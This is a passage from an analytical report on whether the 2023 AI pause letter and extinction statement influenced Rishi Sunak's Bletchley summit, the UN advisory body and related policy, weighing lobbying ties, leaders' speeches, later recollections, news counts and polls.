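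The AI Council was still meeting ministers on 21 June. Its minutes (AI Council, 2023) list university professors alongside members from BT and the AI company Faculty. By September, Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had served on the council, was speaking of it in the past tense. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that there was a serious danger of "regulatory capture", in which companies come to control the rules meant for them (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The government had therefore removed one route for academic advice while giving others to the scientists most worried about extreme risks.

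Ian Hogarth, the investor who became chair of the taskforce, had published an essay in the Financial Times in April calling for a slowdown in the race towards "God-like AI". He told the same committee that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had grown from $20 million to $20 billion in ten years. Matt Clifford, another investor, became one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, pointed out that investors in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, included DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

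The Citizens described the taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest". Paul Christiano, one of its members, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received three grants from Google since 2016, totalling $10 million. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) made the same case, but it was reporting The Citizens' investigation, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

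These ties are real, and officials did not reply when Byline Times asked how they would handle them. But the ties don't explain the summit well, because the government announced it before naming Hogarth. The taskforce could still have influenced the agenda, the guests and the plans for testing. Google's grants don't explain Bengio's conduct well either, because he signed a letter asking for a halt that would have applied to Google.

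The taskforce's membership list is better evidence for the scientists' influence. By the autumn, two prominent people who had written or signed the warnings held official roles in the taskforce, which was preparing for Bletchley. David Krueger, who later said that he had initiated the extinction statement, was one of its expert researchers, and Bengio was also a member. Independent researchers were writing for the government as well. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), published in August, is a guide to AI risk for British policymakers. All of this came too late to affect whether Britain held a summit, but it could still have affected what happened there.

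### Donors and policy networks

In 2023, two investigations by the news organisation Politico drew attention to Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that paid for research and policy work on the long-term risks of AI. The foundation has links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money.

The American investigation, which Lazzaro summarised in October, found that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI for the Senate majority leader each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. Another senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The foundation also had ties to the companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to The Citizens.

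The fellowships were legal, and the organisation behind them was open about their purpose. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service wanted to bring people who understood new technology into government. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing lawmakers' attention from AI's existing harms to distant ones, and that this suited the companies.

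Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most powerful models would cost rich firms like OpenAI and Anthropic the most, and would help smaller competitors exempt from them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the White House, disagreed, arguing that any limit on who could do "risky" work would favour the companies already in the lead. Both could be right, because a licence costs its holder money and also keeps rivals out. Congress had not passed such a rule, and its details would determine which effect was larger.

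The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites Politico's British article as *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. The British case matters more here, since Congress launched none of the three initiatives. The investigations found jobs, grants and acquaintances, which show that people who feared extreme risks were well placed to be heard. But they found no document in which a minister adopts the idea of a summit from one of these people.

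If the network did influence Sunak, it would be hard to say whether the warnings deserved the credit. Open Philanthropy funded researchers who sincerely feared a catastrophe, and some of them wrote or signed public warnings. Their private advice would then be part of the same effort as the letters, but a campaigner could not reproduce it by publishing another letter.

### Did talk of extinction serve the industry?

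AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that campaigns on automated decision-making, has argued that AI companies exaggerated the danger of AI for their own benefit. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts this with the tobacco industry, which delayed regulation by demanding more research into whether smoking was harmful. In his account, politicians had been discussing discrimination, false information and deepfakes, and attention to a future catastrophe made these problems look small. It also allowed the companies to claim that only they could control what they had made.

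Part of his evidence is what executives did afterwards. Some signed the pause letter but did not pause. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in America. Within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. The AI Now Institute adds that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" but was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later.

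However, academics without company jobs signed both texts. Bengio and Stuart Russell had little to gain from protecting OpenAI's products, and Hinton had given up his post at Google. Kayser-Bril calls the extinction statement a letter "by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic", which leaves out the scientists and the non-profit that published it, so a later reader could easily mistake it for an industry document.

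The objection shows that companies did not invent the fear, but it is much weaker against the claim that they used it. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret plan unlikely, and writes that executives more probably saw the power of the story and pushed it. Their talk of extinction would have been less convincing without the scientists. If this account is right, the warnings did contribute to what governments did, though perhaps in a way the scientists disliked.

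The industry was also divided. Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained to the British government that its focus on safety was "putting people off AI", a former official told Dunn. Before the summit, Ben Brooks of Stability AI sat on a panel that criticised the emphasis on existential risk, Computer Weekly reported, although his chief executive had signed the pause letter. Both companies released models that anyone could download and change, and strict rules for powerful models threatened their business more than OpenAI's. So if the strategy existed, only a few companies pursued it.

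The talk of catastrophe did not keep those companies free of rules either, since the final AI Act placed extra duties on the makers of the most powerful models. Phillips, who takes the danger of superintelligence very seriously, wrote that the firms were "not keen" on outside regulation and preferred to test their own models. He wanted independent audits before release, a cap on computing power and physical security around advanced systems. So belief in extreme risk can lead people to demand more than the companies wanted to accept.

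AlgorithmWatch has also published a more cautious version of its case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously, but that both company heads and influential scientists hold extreme views. They argue that such views weaken the governance of AI, which could be true regardless of who started them or why.

### Comparing requests with results

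A meeting gives someone an opportunity to influence a decision, but political scientists who study lobbying need more evidence to tell whether that person did. In a 2008 article on measuring the influence of interest groups in the European Union, Andreas Dür discussed two methods besides process tracing. "Attributed influence" means asking lobbyists, officials or outside experts who mattered. This is easy, but people may exaggerate their own importance or name groups based on reputation. "Preference attainment" means comparing what each group wanted with what governments did.

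A policy can match what a company wanted without the company having caused it. Suppose a scale runs from 0, no rules for powerful AI, to 10, a complete halt, and policy starts at 2. A company wants 4, campaigners want 9, and the government moves to 4. The company got exactly what it wanted, but if the government would have stayed at 2 without the campaigners, they caused the whole change. If the government would have moved to 4 anyway because of ChatGPT, the company was lucky.

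The method works even when the lobbying left no trace, since it needs only the requests and the result. But it cannot by itself distinguish influence from luck, so Dür recommended combining the methods. The researcher must also find out what a group really wanted, because lobbyists may ask for more than they expect to get, or publicly support a rule they oppose in private.

| Who asked | Request | What had happened by November 2023 |
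|---|---|---|
| Pause letter's signatories | Six-month halt | No halt |
| Pause letter's signatories | Outside audits | Some governments and companies agreed on safety testing, without legal force |
| Altman and two OpenAI colleagues | International agency with inspectors | More summits planned, no agency |
| Macon-Cooney and colleagues | End of the AI Council | Council no longer existed |
| Macon-Cooney and colleagues | National laboratory for testing AI | AI Safety Institute |
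| Macon-Cooney and colleagues | UN framework on safeguards | UN advisory body, no framework |
| Clegg | Less emphasis on safety | Summit on AI safety |

The Blair–Hague report is the most likely to have influenced policy. The Sentinel it proposed was more ambitious than the institute Britain set up, but the two are closely similar. The report may have influenced the government, or Phillips, as a former insider, may have known what officials were already considering and recommended some of it.

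Sunak's promise not to "rush to regulate" seems to have suited the companies, but they may not have needed to lobby for it, because the government had preferred voluntary measures since July 2022, before most ministers had heard of OpenAI. Firms across the sector had asked for clarity and oversight rather than a hands-off government, according to ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*.

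Governments mostly adopted measures that the leading companies and worried scientists could both accept, namely testing, research and international meetings. They did not adopt the proposed halt, which the companies would not observe. Perhaps ministers needed the companies' consent, because only the companies could give them access to the models. Or perhaps they chose the least demanding measures on a long list, and the companies did not object to those.

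### The same people lobbied and signed

The three company heads who met Sunak on 24 May also signed the extinction statement. If their conversation persuaded him to hold a summit, one researcher could count it as company lobbying and another as a warning from experts, even if they agreed on every fact. Statisticians call this an identification problem. When two possible causes always appear together, data about their joint effect cannot show what each contributed.

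To separate the influence of companies from that of scientists' warnings, researchers need cases of one without the other. Companies met leaders in Tokyo, Washington and Darlington without raising extinction, as far as the records show. Hinton briefed a minister, Burghart, without a company present. One case is too few to compare with the others, especially as Burghart did not decide on the summit. Records of similar briefings by Bengio or Russell before June 2023, with notes of what ministers did next, would help a great deal.

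Researchers can also look for points on which scientists and companies disagreed. An early draft of the summit's plans with binding limits on computing power, or legal liability for developers, would suggest that officials were listening to scientists more than to companies. If those items were removed after a meeting with company heads, that would be evidence of lobbying. The published results cannot show this because they leave out proposals that were dropped.

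Some of the missing papers may be obtainable. DSIT's *Response* (2025) partly released the briefings and notes that Britain's technology department held on a minister's 2024 meetings with technology companies, after a request for them. The 2023 papers to request are the note of Hinton's conversation with Burghart, with its list of recipients, and the briefing that de Zoete arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic. If the note reached Downing Street before 24 May and an official cited it in advice to Sunak, the case for the scientists' influence would be much stronger. If the company briefing came first and already contained a proposal for a summit, most of the credit would go to the companies, even if the people giving the briefing were scientists who believed what they said.

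## How officials explained their decisions, at the time and later

Most of the papers that would show who persuaded Rishi Sunak are still unpublished, but he and other leaders have explained their decisions in public. In 2023 several of them cited the warnings in speeches or answers to reporters. Sunak and people around him have since described the decisions again, in one case three years later.

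Speeches from 2023 record what leaders said at the time, but leaders use speeches to persuade, and the reasons they gave may not be the ones that moved them. Officials looking back years later have less need to persuade anyone, but their memories may have changed, and they know how events turned out.

### Twelve lawmakers who cited the pause letter

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act called for a world summit on advanced AI in an appeal to President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. Inquirer Technology attributed this call to the European Union as a whole. The call made the news on 17 April, less than three weeks after the pause letter did.

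They cited the pause letter directly. According to The Jerusalem Post, they disagreed with some of its "more alarmist statements" but shared its "core message", which they took to be that the rapid development of powerful AI called for political action. They also gave a reason of their own, writing that wide public access to powerful AI and its fast improvement over the past year had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work", as TNW reported.

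This is better evidence of influence than most of the later quotations, because the lawmakers had no summit to justify and little to gain from citing a letter they found alarmist. The letter probably affected at least when they wrote. But they dropped its main request, a six-month halt, and called for a summit, which its signatories had not requested. They might also have written something similar without the letter, since they were already negotiating rules for the same systems and ChatGPT had made them reconsider their approach.

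Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was delighted. He told Reuters that a key goal of the pause letter had been to "mainstream the conversation" about policy. The letter had achieved that with twelve lawmakers, and Tegmark said they could think what they liked as long as they did the right thing.

The lawmakers' proposal is harder to link to the Bletchley summit. Neither Biden nor von der Leyen called a summit, and Sunak did not mention the lawmakers when he later explained why he had called one. But newspapers reported their proposal seven weeks before his announcement, so his staff could have got the idea from that coverage.

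### Sunak's first response to the extinction statement

Sunak's first response to the extinction statement might show whether it changed his mind. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* dates his spoken remarks to Tuesday, which was 30 May, the day the statement came out. ITV News' *Should Artificial Intelligence be regulated after warnings humanity could face 'extinction'?* (2023) mentioned a response from him on 31 May.

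Sunak's remarks, as quoted more fully in the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, were less dramatic than the headlines. He began with the benefits of AI, such as new antibiotics. He then said that AI had to be safe, and that this was why he had met the heads of AI companies the week before. He had also discussed it at the G7 and would soon raise it in the United States. He expected the reports about existential risk to worry people, and he wanted to reassure them.

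He answered the statement by listing what he had already done, and announced nothing new. STV News reported that he told broadcasters Britain could play a "leadership role" by working with companies and other countries. This is similar to the joint statement of 24 May, in which the UK Government described the country as well placed to lead the international discussion.

The prime minister described his policy in much the same way on the day of the statement as he had six days earlier. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the statement changed his mind, because he would naturally point to what he had already done when asked about a news story, and he would have wanted to consult Biden before announcing a summit.

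In an interview with The Times, Stuart Russell said that civil servants had also warned ministers that AI could create an existential threat, but that ministers still favoured a light touch. LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reported the interview on 13 May.

Russell had advised Downing Street, but he was not a neutral witness, because he had also signed the pause letter and was pressing for stricter rules. If he was right, private warnings from officials had not been enough to change the policy by mid-May. Downing Street then became more willing to talk about the danger in public, perhaps because of the public warnings, the company heads, or the number of people who were by then saying the same thing.

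Sunak came closest to naming the warnings as a reason on 12 June, five days after announcing the summit. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about its dangers, including the most extreme ones. He said "that's why" leading on AI also meant leading on safety.

Sunak's words describe a cause, but he had an obvious reason to choose them. He was explaining to a technology industry audience, whose investment he wanted, why he kept talking about risk. The industry's own pioneers were the best people to cite. The next day, Hayward (2023) wrote in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* that the government had begun to brief journalists about a tougher approach while scientists issued "apocalyptic warnings" and people panicked about ChatGPT. Hayward did not try to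 separate the influence of the warnings from that of the panic, and nothing in Sunak's speech would have helped him do so.

### Guterres changed his reasons but kept his plan

Guterres also discussed the warnings on 12 June, at a press briefing about lies and hate speech online (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He said that the alarm over generative AI was loudest among its developers, that experts had compared the threat with nuclear war, and that "we must take those warnings seriously". He added that the new technology must not distract people from the harm digital platforms were already doing.

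An Associated Press reporter then brought up the letter signed by 350 top scientists and asked whether the UN should bring world leaders together to discuss AI. Guterres answered that a member state had already announced a summit and that he did not want to compete with it. Instead, he planned to create a high-level advisory body on AI right after a UN development summit in September.

The UN had therefore decided by 12 June at the latest to go ahead with the body. Guterres gave this answer thirteen days after the extinction statement, in reply to a question about it. The timing seems to be strong evidence that the statement revived the plan, although he had already promised such a body in 2020. Supporters of almost any explanation could quote from this briefing, because Guterres also told reporters that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently attended a meeting of his senior managers,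 along with several other experts. He also spoke favourably of an international agency like the one that Altman and his colleagues had proposed in May.

In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, delivered on 18 July, Guterres (2023) combined several reasons. He said he had told the General Assembly about AI's importance six years earlier, that generative AI had "shocked and impressed" him, and that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. He then said the technology's creators had warned of existential risks, before describing the advisory body as a first step.

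The warnings had almost disappeared from Guterres's remarks by 26 October, when he launched his Advisory Body and declined to discuss doomsday scenarios. In *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, he opened with the past year's advances and described watching himself give a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak.

Guterres was defending the same plan throughout, but to different audiences. In June reporters were asking him about extinction, and in July he was speaking to the UN Security Council. A historian would give the scientists much of the credit for the UN body after reading only the June briefing, but would credit ChatGPT after reading only the October speech.

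### Why leaders preferred to quote the developers

Von der Leyen used the warnings to argue for a new global panel on AI. At the G20 summit on 10 September, she called it "telling" that even the makers of AI wanted political leaders to regulate it (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). Three days later, in her annual address to the European Parliament, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, she repeated the extinction statement and asked for a panel of scientists, companies and independent experts (ANSA, 2023). Her model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

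Governments had not agreed to such a panel, so she was not defending a decision they had already made. Seven weeks later, the countries at Bletchley agreed to produce the "State of the Science" report, which the British organisers also modelled loosely on the IPCC. The extinction statement was therefore part of the public argument for an expert assessment before governments agreed to one. This is only modest support for the view that the statement influenced what the summit produced, because Canada and France had announced an international panel on AI in 2018, long before the statement was published.

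Sunak quoted the extinction statement on 26 October, too late for the quotation to reveal much about what caused the initiatives. According to the UK Government transcript, he also told people not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He then said that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of AI's "biggest developers" gave such warnings. He announced a mild measure, a new institute rather than new laws.

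| Date (2023) | Speaker | Warning cited | Proposal it supported | Status of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Twelve EU lawmakers | Pause letter | World summit | Not agreed |
| 30 May | Sunak | Extinction statement | Talks with companies and other countries | Under way |
| 12 June | Sunak | AI's "pioneers" | British leadership on AI safety | Summit already announced |
| 12 June | Guterres | Developers, scientists and experts | UN advisory body | Promised in 2020, now going ahead |
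| 13 September | von der Leyen | Extinction statement | Global expert panel | Not agreed |
| 26 October | Sunak | Extinction statement | Summit and AI Safety Institute | Summit arranged, institute new |

A quotation shows that the speaker expected the warning to persuade an audience. Quoting famous experts makes it easier for a prime minister to defend an unusual summit to his own party and to other governments, but the warning could have helped in this way without having prompted the decision to hold the summit.

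After the spring, all three leaders stressed that the people raising the alarm were the people building the technology, which suggests that they found this part of the warnings useful. A company head who calls his own product dangerous seems to be speaking against his own interests, so he is harder to dismiss than a campaigner. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, which may be why leaders quoted the statement more. If so, the same statement signed only by professors would have been less useful to them.

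### Clifford's explanation to Parliament

Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two summit representatives, explained the decision to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023, six days after the summit ended (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Emran Mian, a senior official at the technology department, sat beside him.

Clifford said that Sunak had decided "in the summer" to hold the summit because of the state of the technology, and he described governments as being in "the calm before the storm". Consumers and businesses already had access to powerful systems such as ChatGPT, whose abilities had surprised their makers. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million, and Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost between 10 and 100 times as much. More investment made models more capable, but nobody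 could predict which new abilities a model would have, and almost anyone would be able to use it.

Nobody at the session mentioned the pause letter or the extinction statement. On its face, this is evidence that the initiatives were caused by the ChatGPT shock, combined with a forecast about the next generation of models, rather than by the warnings.

But the committee's chair had asked Clifford how he defined safety, not who had persuaded the prime minister. Clifford also had a reason to leave the warnings out. Critics had accused the organisers of neglecting present harms such as bias, and he assured the MPs that his was "not a doom and gloom story", which would have been harder to believe if he had cited a statement about extinction.

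He had been much gloomier in June. Two days before Britain announced the summit, The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported his view that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans". He also said that without global regulation, there could be systems that people would struggle to control. So one of Sunak's advisers publicly expressed views close to those of the scientists. He may have reached them independently, as an investor who had spent twelve years in new technology, or taken them from the warnings.

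The signatories of the pause letter had written that not even the creators of the new systems could understand or predict them, and in November Clifford told the committee almost the same thing. He could have absorbed the argument from the letter without remembering or naming it, so his silence about the letter does not show that it had no influence on him. But the AI companies were telling the government the same thing, and he could have learned it from them.

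His testimony is also vague about the date. He placed Sunak's speech of 12 June "earlier in the summer", so he counted that date as summer, and he may have counted late May too. It is unclear whether he saw the decision being made. The press called him Sunak's adviser on AI in early June, but he told the committee that he had arrived in the department at the end of August, ten weeks before he testified.

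Clifford also gave another reason for the emphasis on safety. When people asked why he, an investor, was not promoting innovation instead, he replied that the public would only adopt AI that was safe. Ministers had said much the same when they funded the taskforce in April, before Hinton's resignation made the news. The government therefore had an economic argument for talking about safety that did not depend on fear of extinction, though this argument explains less well why Britain wanted a meeting about catastrophe.

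### The declaration that Sunak could not yet have read in public

In January 2025 TIME published an account of Sunak's meeting with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May 2023. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that, after a polite discussion of AI's opportunities for the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. They said he asked why the three men had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TIME also reported that he invited them to the summit and got them to agree to let his government test new models before release.

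The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting at which the prime minister reportedly raised it himself in a discussion of the summit. The report, if accurate, would be strong evidence of the statement's influence.

Sunak cannot have meant the pause letter, because none of the three had signed it and it was about halting training. He may have seen a draft of the extinction statement, since some people had it before publication. If so, TIME's sources remembered correctly, and he could have asked the question because he was surprised to see the names.

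The other possibility is that the sources merged two memories. They were speaking long after the week in which the same three men visited Downing Street and then signed a famous one-sentence declaration on the same subject. If Sunak asked about Altman's recent proposal for an agency like the one for nuclear energy, someone could easily have remembered his question later as being about the declaration.

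Merged memories seem more likely. Confusing the order of two events less than a week apart is an ordinary mistake, and nobody has documented a leak of the private draft to Downing Street. The joint statement of 24 May also does not mention a declaration, though officials would probably have left out an unpublished one.

The account of the invitation also has a problem with dates. TIME refers to the summit that Britain was planning for November, but on 7 June the government was still promising only a summit "this autumn". The reporter may simply have added the month for readers, but it is still a sign that details from later in the year had entered the account.

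The readings lead to different conclusions about the statement.

| What happened | What it means for the extinction statement |
|---|---|
| Sunak had seen the draft and invited the company heads on 24 May | It may have helped cause the summit, but in private and before publication |
| He invited them on 24 May but had not seen the draft | It did not cause the summit, though it may have affected the subject, guests or final text |
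| He asked about the declaration and invited them after 30 May | It may have helped cause the summit |

Even if Sunak had seen the draft, it might not have given him the idea for a summit. If he invited the company heads at the same meeting, he was already considering a summit before he heard their answers, and the draft would have had to reach him before he began considering it.

A few records would settle most of this. The Center for AI Safety should know when each company head signed and who received the draft. Downing Street would normally have prepared a briefing for the meeting and kept a note of the discussion. If the briefing mentions the declaration, Sunak knew about it privately. If the note records an invitation but no declaration, TIME's sources merged two memories. The companies may also have kept notes, which would be especially useful because British officials took no part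 in writing them.

### What Sunak remembered in 2026

Sunak described the same meeting in May 2026 in "AI's Mythos Moment", an episode of *Tools and Weapons*, the podcast presented by Microsoft president Brad Smith. He said that "a particular moment" had led to the summit. By his account, the three company heads had come to Downing Street to tell him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for the risks. He said he thought about this overnight and told his team the next day that they had to do something, and that world leaders needed a meeting devoted to AI, with the companies in the room.

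By his account, the decision dates from 25 May, five days before the extinction statement came out, and the immediate cause was a private warning from the heads of three companies. He did not mention the statement, the pause letter or Hinton in this explanation.

Sunak's recollection conflicts with TIME's version, in which he surprised his guests by raising the risks and invited them to a summit during the meeting. He remembers them coming to warn him, and thinking of a summit afterwards.

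His statements from 2023 better fit TIME's account of who raised the risks. When the extinction statement came out, he said he had met the company heads to discuss guardrails. He had also spoken of guardrails in Japan on 18 May, so he was already thinking about safety when the company heads arrived. Perhaps both sides came intending to raise the subject, and each remembers having done so.

The disagreement about the invitation may be smaller than it looks. TIME reports that weeks after the meeting, Downing Street staff were still trying to work out what the companies' promise of "early or priority access" to their models meant. If such an important promise was that vague, the invitation could have been vague too. Sunak might have said on 24 May that he wanted to bring countries and companies together, and asked his team the next day to arrange it.

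Sunak is now a paid adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, describes him as a man paid to fend off regulators. Sunak's story presents both him and Anthropic favourably. In it, Anthropic's chief executive voluntarily warns a government about his own product, and Sunak listens, reflects and acts within a day.

But the story helps critics who say that AI companies steered British policy. A former prime minister worried about that accusation would do better to say that he had raised the risks himself, as he does in TIME's account. His jobs therefore give more reason to doubt the story's flattering tone than its date.

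Sunak's other recent statements add little. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026), he said in Delhi in February 2026 that the first summit "began with safety" because of new risks, but did not say who had pointed them out to him. He also stressed how quickly ChatGPT had spread, as he did in his interview with Elliott. Like Guterres, he seems to choose the reason that suits the occasion. In Delhi he used ChatGPT's rapid spread to argue for regular summits, much as he had used the experts' warnings in 2023.

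### How far to trust each account

How soon an official gave an account matters most for establishing the order of events, because officials get dates slightly wrong even in careful speech. Mian told MPs that Ian Hogarth had arrived to chair the taskforce about six months earlier, but the government had named him less than five months before. Von der Leyen told the G20 that the EU had presented its AI law in 2020, but the Commission proposed it in 2021. Sunak recalled demanding a summit in "early '23", which does not fit a meeting at the end of May. These errors hardly matter in themselves, but the case for the extinction statement depends on a gap of six days, and nobody's unaided memory is reliable enough to settle that after twenty months, let alone three years.

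An early account can still mislead about motives. Sunak's remarks of 30 May are reliably dated and the closest in time to the decision, but he made them to calm the public. They are therefore poor evidence of his private fears, though they strongly suggest that he was not yet ready to announce a summit.

Everyone in this story has an interest in the subject, so it helps to ask what a speaker gains from a particular claim. The EU lawmakers' admission that they shared the core message of a letter they disliked deserves more weight than Sunak's praise for people he was trying to attract to Britain. Readers cannot apply this test to TIME's two sources, because they don't know whether those people worked for Downing Street, the companies or neither.

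TIME's article and Sunak's account on the podcast both place the conversation in the Cabinet Room, but this agreement adds little evidence if one account influenced the other. Sunak could have read the article before he recorded the podcast. TIME's two sources could also have discussed the meeting many times before they spoke to a reporter, so they may have been repeating each other.

A better witness would be someone who learned of the summit separately. An American official whom the British consulted before Sunak's visit to Washington might remember or have a record of when the request arrived. Mian said the civil servants who worked on the summit were also handling the G7 process, so their diaries might show when a second project appeared.

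Sunak's account fits the dated records fairly well. The joint statement confirms that he and the company heads discussed existential threats on 24 May. A decision the next day would also have left ten days to prepare before the press first reported a summit, at least twice as long as a decision prompted by the extinction statement would have left. But the records support his timetable better than the motive he gave, since none of them shows that the company heads' warning prompted his decision.

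On present evidence, Sunak probably decided to hold a summit before the extinction statement was published. The effect of the earlier warnings is harder to judge, because the pause letter or Hinton's resignation could have made him more willing to listen to the company heads. He has not said that either did, but people rarely remember what made them receptive to a conversation. A Downing Street email from 25 May with instructions to plan a summit and the reasons for it would be stronger evidence than all of these recollections.

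## Measures of public and political attention

Rishi Sunak may have been ready to listen to the three company heads in May 2023 because AI and its dangers had been in the news for months. If so, the warnings could have influenced him without his reading them, by changing what journalists, voters and members of parliament talked about. Counts of news articles and parliamentary debates show a very large rise in attention to AI after ChatGPT's release. They give much less clear evidence of how much attention to the risk of extinction rose, and how much of that rise came from the warnings.

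### News coverage and web searches

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. It uses 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, the Guardian and Fox News. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the abstract gives the increase as tenfold. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, but the increase is so large that this is unlikely to explain most of it.

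They also plotted Google searches, which rose sharply after the release. They describe the rise as several orders of magnitude, but Google reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100, which is too coarse to measure a rise that large reliably.

Coverage of danger grew faster than coverage of AI as a whole. The share of articles with language about risk, crime or harm rose from 38 to 45 per cent, and words such as "warn" and "warning" tripled as a share of the text. Two of the researchers read 200 sentences about danger from each period. The proportion in which AI was the source of the danger rose from about a third before ChatGPT to about two thirds afterwards. Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, to between 28 and 31 per cent of the sentences.

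The coverage shows less sign of a shift towards extinction risk. About 1.9 per cent of the articles mentioned artificial general intelligence in each period, and the share that used language about catastrophes also stayed roughly the same. Because total coverage grew so much, readers still came across these subjects far more often. The number of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence rose from 15 to 100.

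The two six-month averages cannot isolate the effect of the pause letter, because the second period also includes the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. The data stop on 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, so they are almost no use for measuring its effect. Ryazanov and colleagues also left out newspapers with paywalls, some of which may matter more to ministers than the free sites.

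For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), Nerlich searched a news database for articles about AI that used the phrase "existential risk". She ran the search on 8 June 2023, the day after Britain announced its summit, and found more than 2,000 articles in English since 2005, with a marked rise from about 2017. About 200 were in British newspapers, an average of roughly one a month since the first in 2007.

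British journalists therefore knew of the subject long before ChatGPT, though they rarely wrote about it. Nerlich describes the discussion as exploding in 2023, but her totals combine all the years, so they do not show the size of the jump. Her search would also have missed some coverage of the warnings, because the extinction statement does not contain the word "existential".

In August 2023 Janjeva and colleagues wrote in their guide for British policymakers that public attention had moved towards existential risks "in recent months", but they gave no figures. Their footnote cites the extinction statement and a paper by Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement. These sources show that experts were issuing warnings, but not how many people were paying attention.

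### Mentions of AI in parliaments

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), from Stanford University's research institute HAI, counts mentions of AI in the legislative records of 80 countries. Mentions rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, an increase of 74 per cent. Britain had the most in 2023, with 405, followed by the United States with 240 and Australia with 227. In the US Congress, proposed bills related to AI rose from 88 to 181 over the same period.

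The institute links the rise in mentions to systems such as ChatGPT. This is plausible, but a yearly total doesn't show whether mentions rose because of ChatGPT, the warnings or the initiatives themselves. The British total of 405 includes politicians' discussions of both ChatGPT in February and the Bletchley summit in November. Some of those mentions therefore resulted from Sunak's decision to hold the summit and cannot have contributed to it. The search term was "artificial intelligence", so debates about hospital scans and human extinction counted equally.

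The British figure also depends on how the institute counts mentions. In the 2024 edition, Britain had 1,490 mentions from 2016 to 2023, the most of any country. For the next edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the institute counted each parliamentary session only once, however often AI came up in it. Britain's total fell by more than half, to 710, even though the period was a year longer, and Spain took first place with 1,200. The worldwide figure for 2023 fell to 1,557. Although the institute calls the differences minor, Britain's was large, and much of its apparent lead probably came from repeated mentions in the same sessions.

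### What the polls asked

Pollsters began asking about the warnings within days of their publication. On 3 April, five days after the pause letter made the news, YouGov (2023) asked Americans about a six-month pause. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports a similar poll that the think tank Rethink Priorities ran on 14 April. The think tank polled Americans again in early June, about the extinction statement. In August the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, commissioned a poll with nearly the same wording, described in the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*.

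The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked a more open question. Before mentioning AI, it had people name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century.

| Date (2023) | Pollster | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | YouGov | 20,810 US adults | Support for a six-month pause, after a description of the letter | 69% for, 13% against |
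| 14 April | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 US adults | Support for a pause on some AI research | 51% for, 25% against |
| April | Existential Risk Observatory | 350 US residents | Three possible causes of human extinction | 12.3% named AI |
| 2–3 June | Rethink Priorities | US adults | Agreement with the extinction statement | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed |
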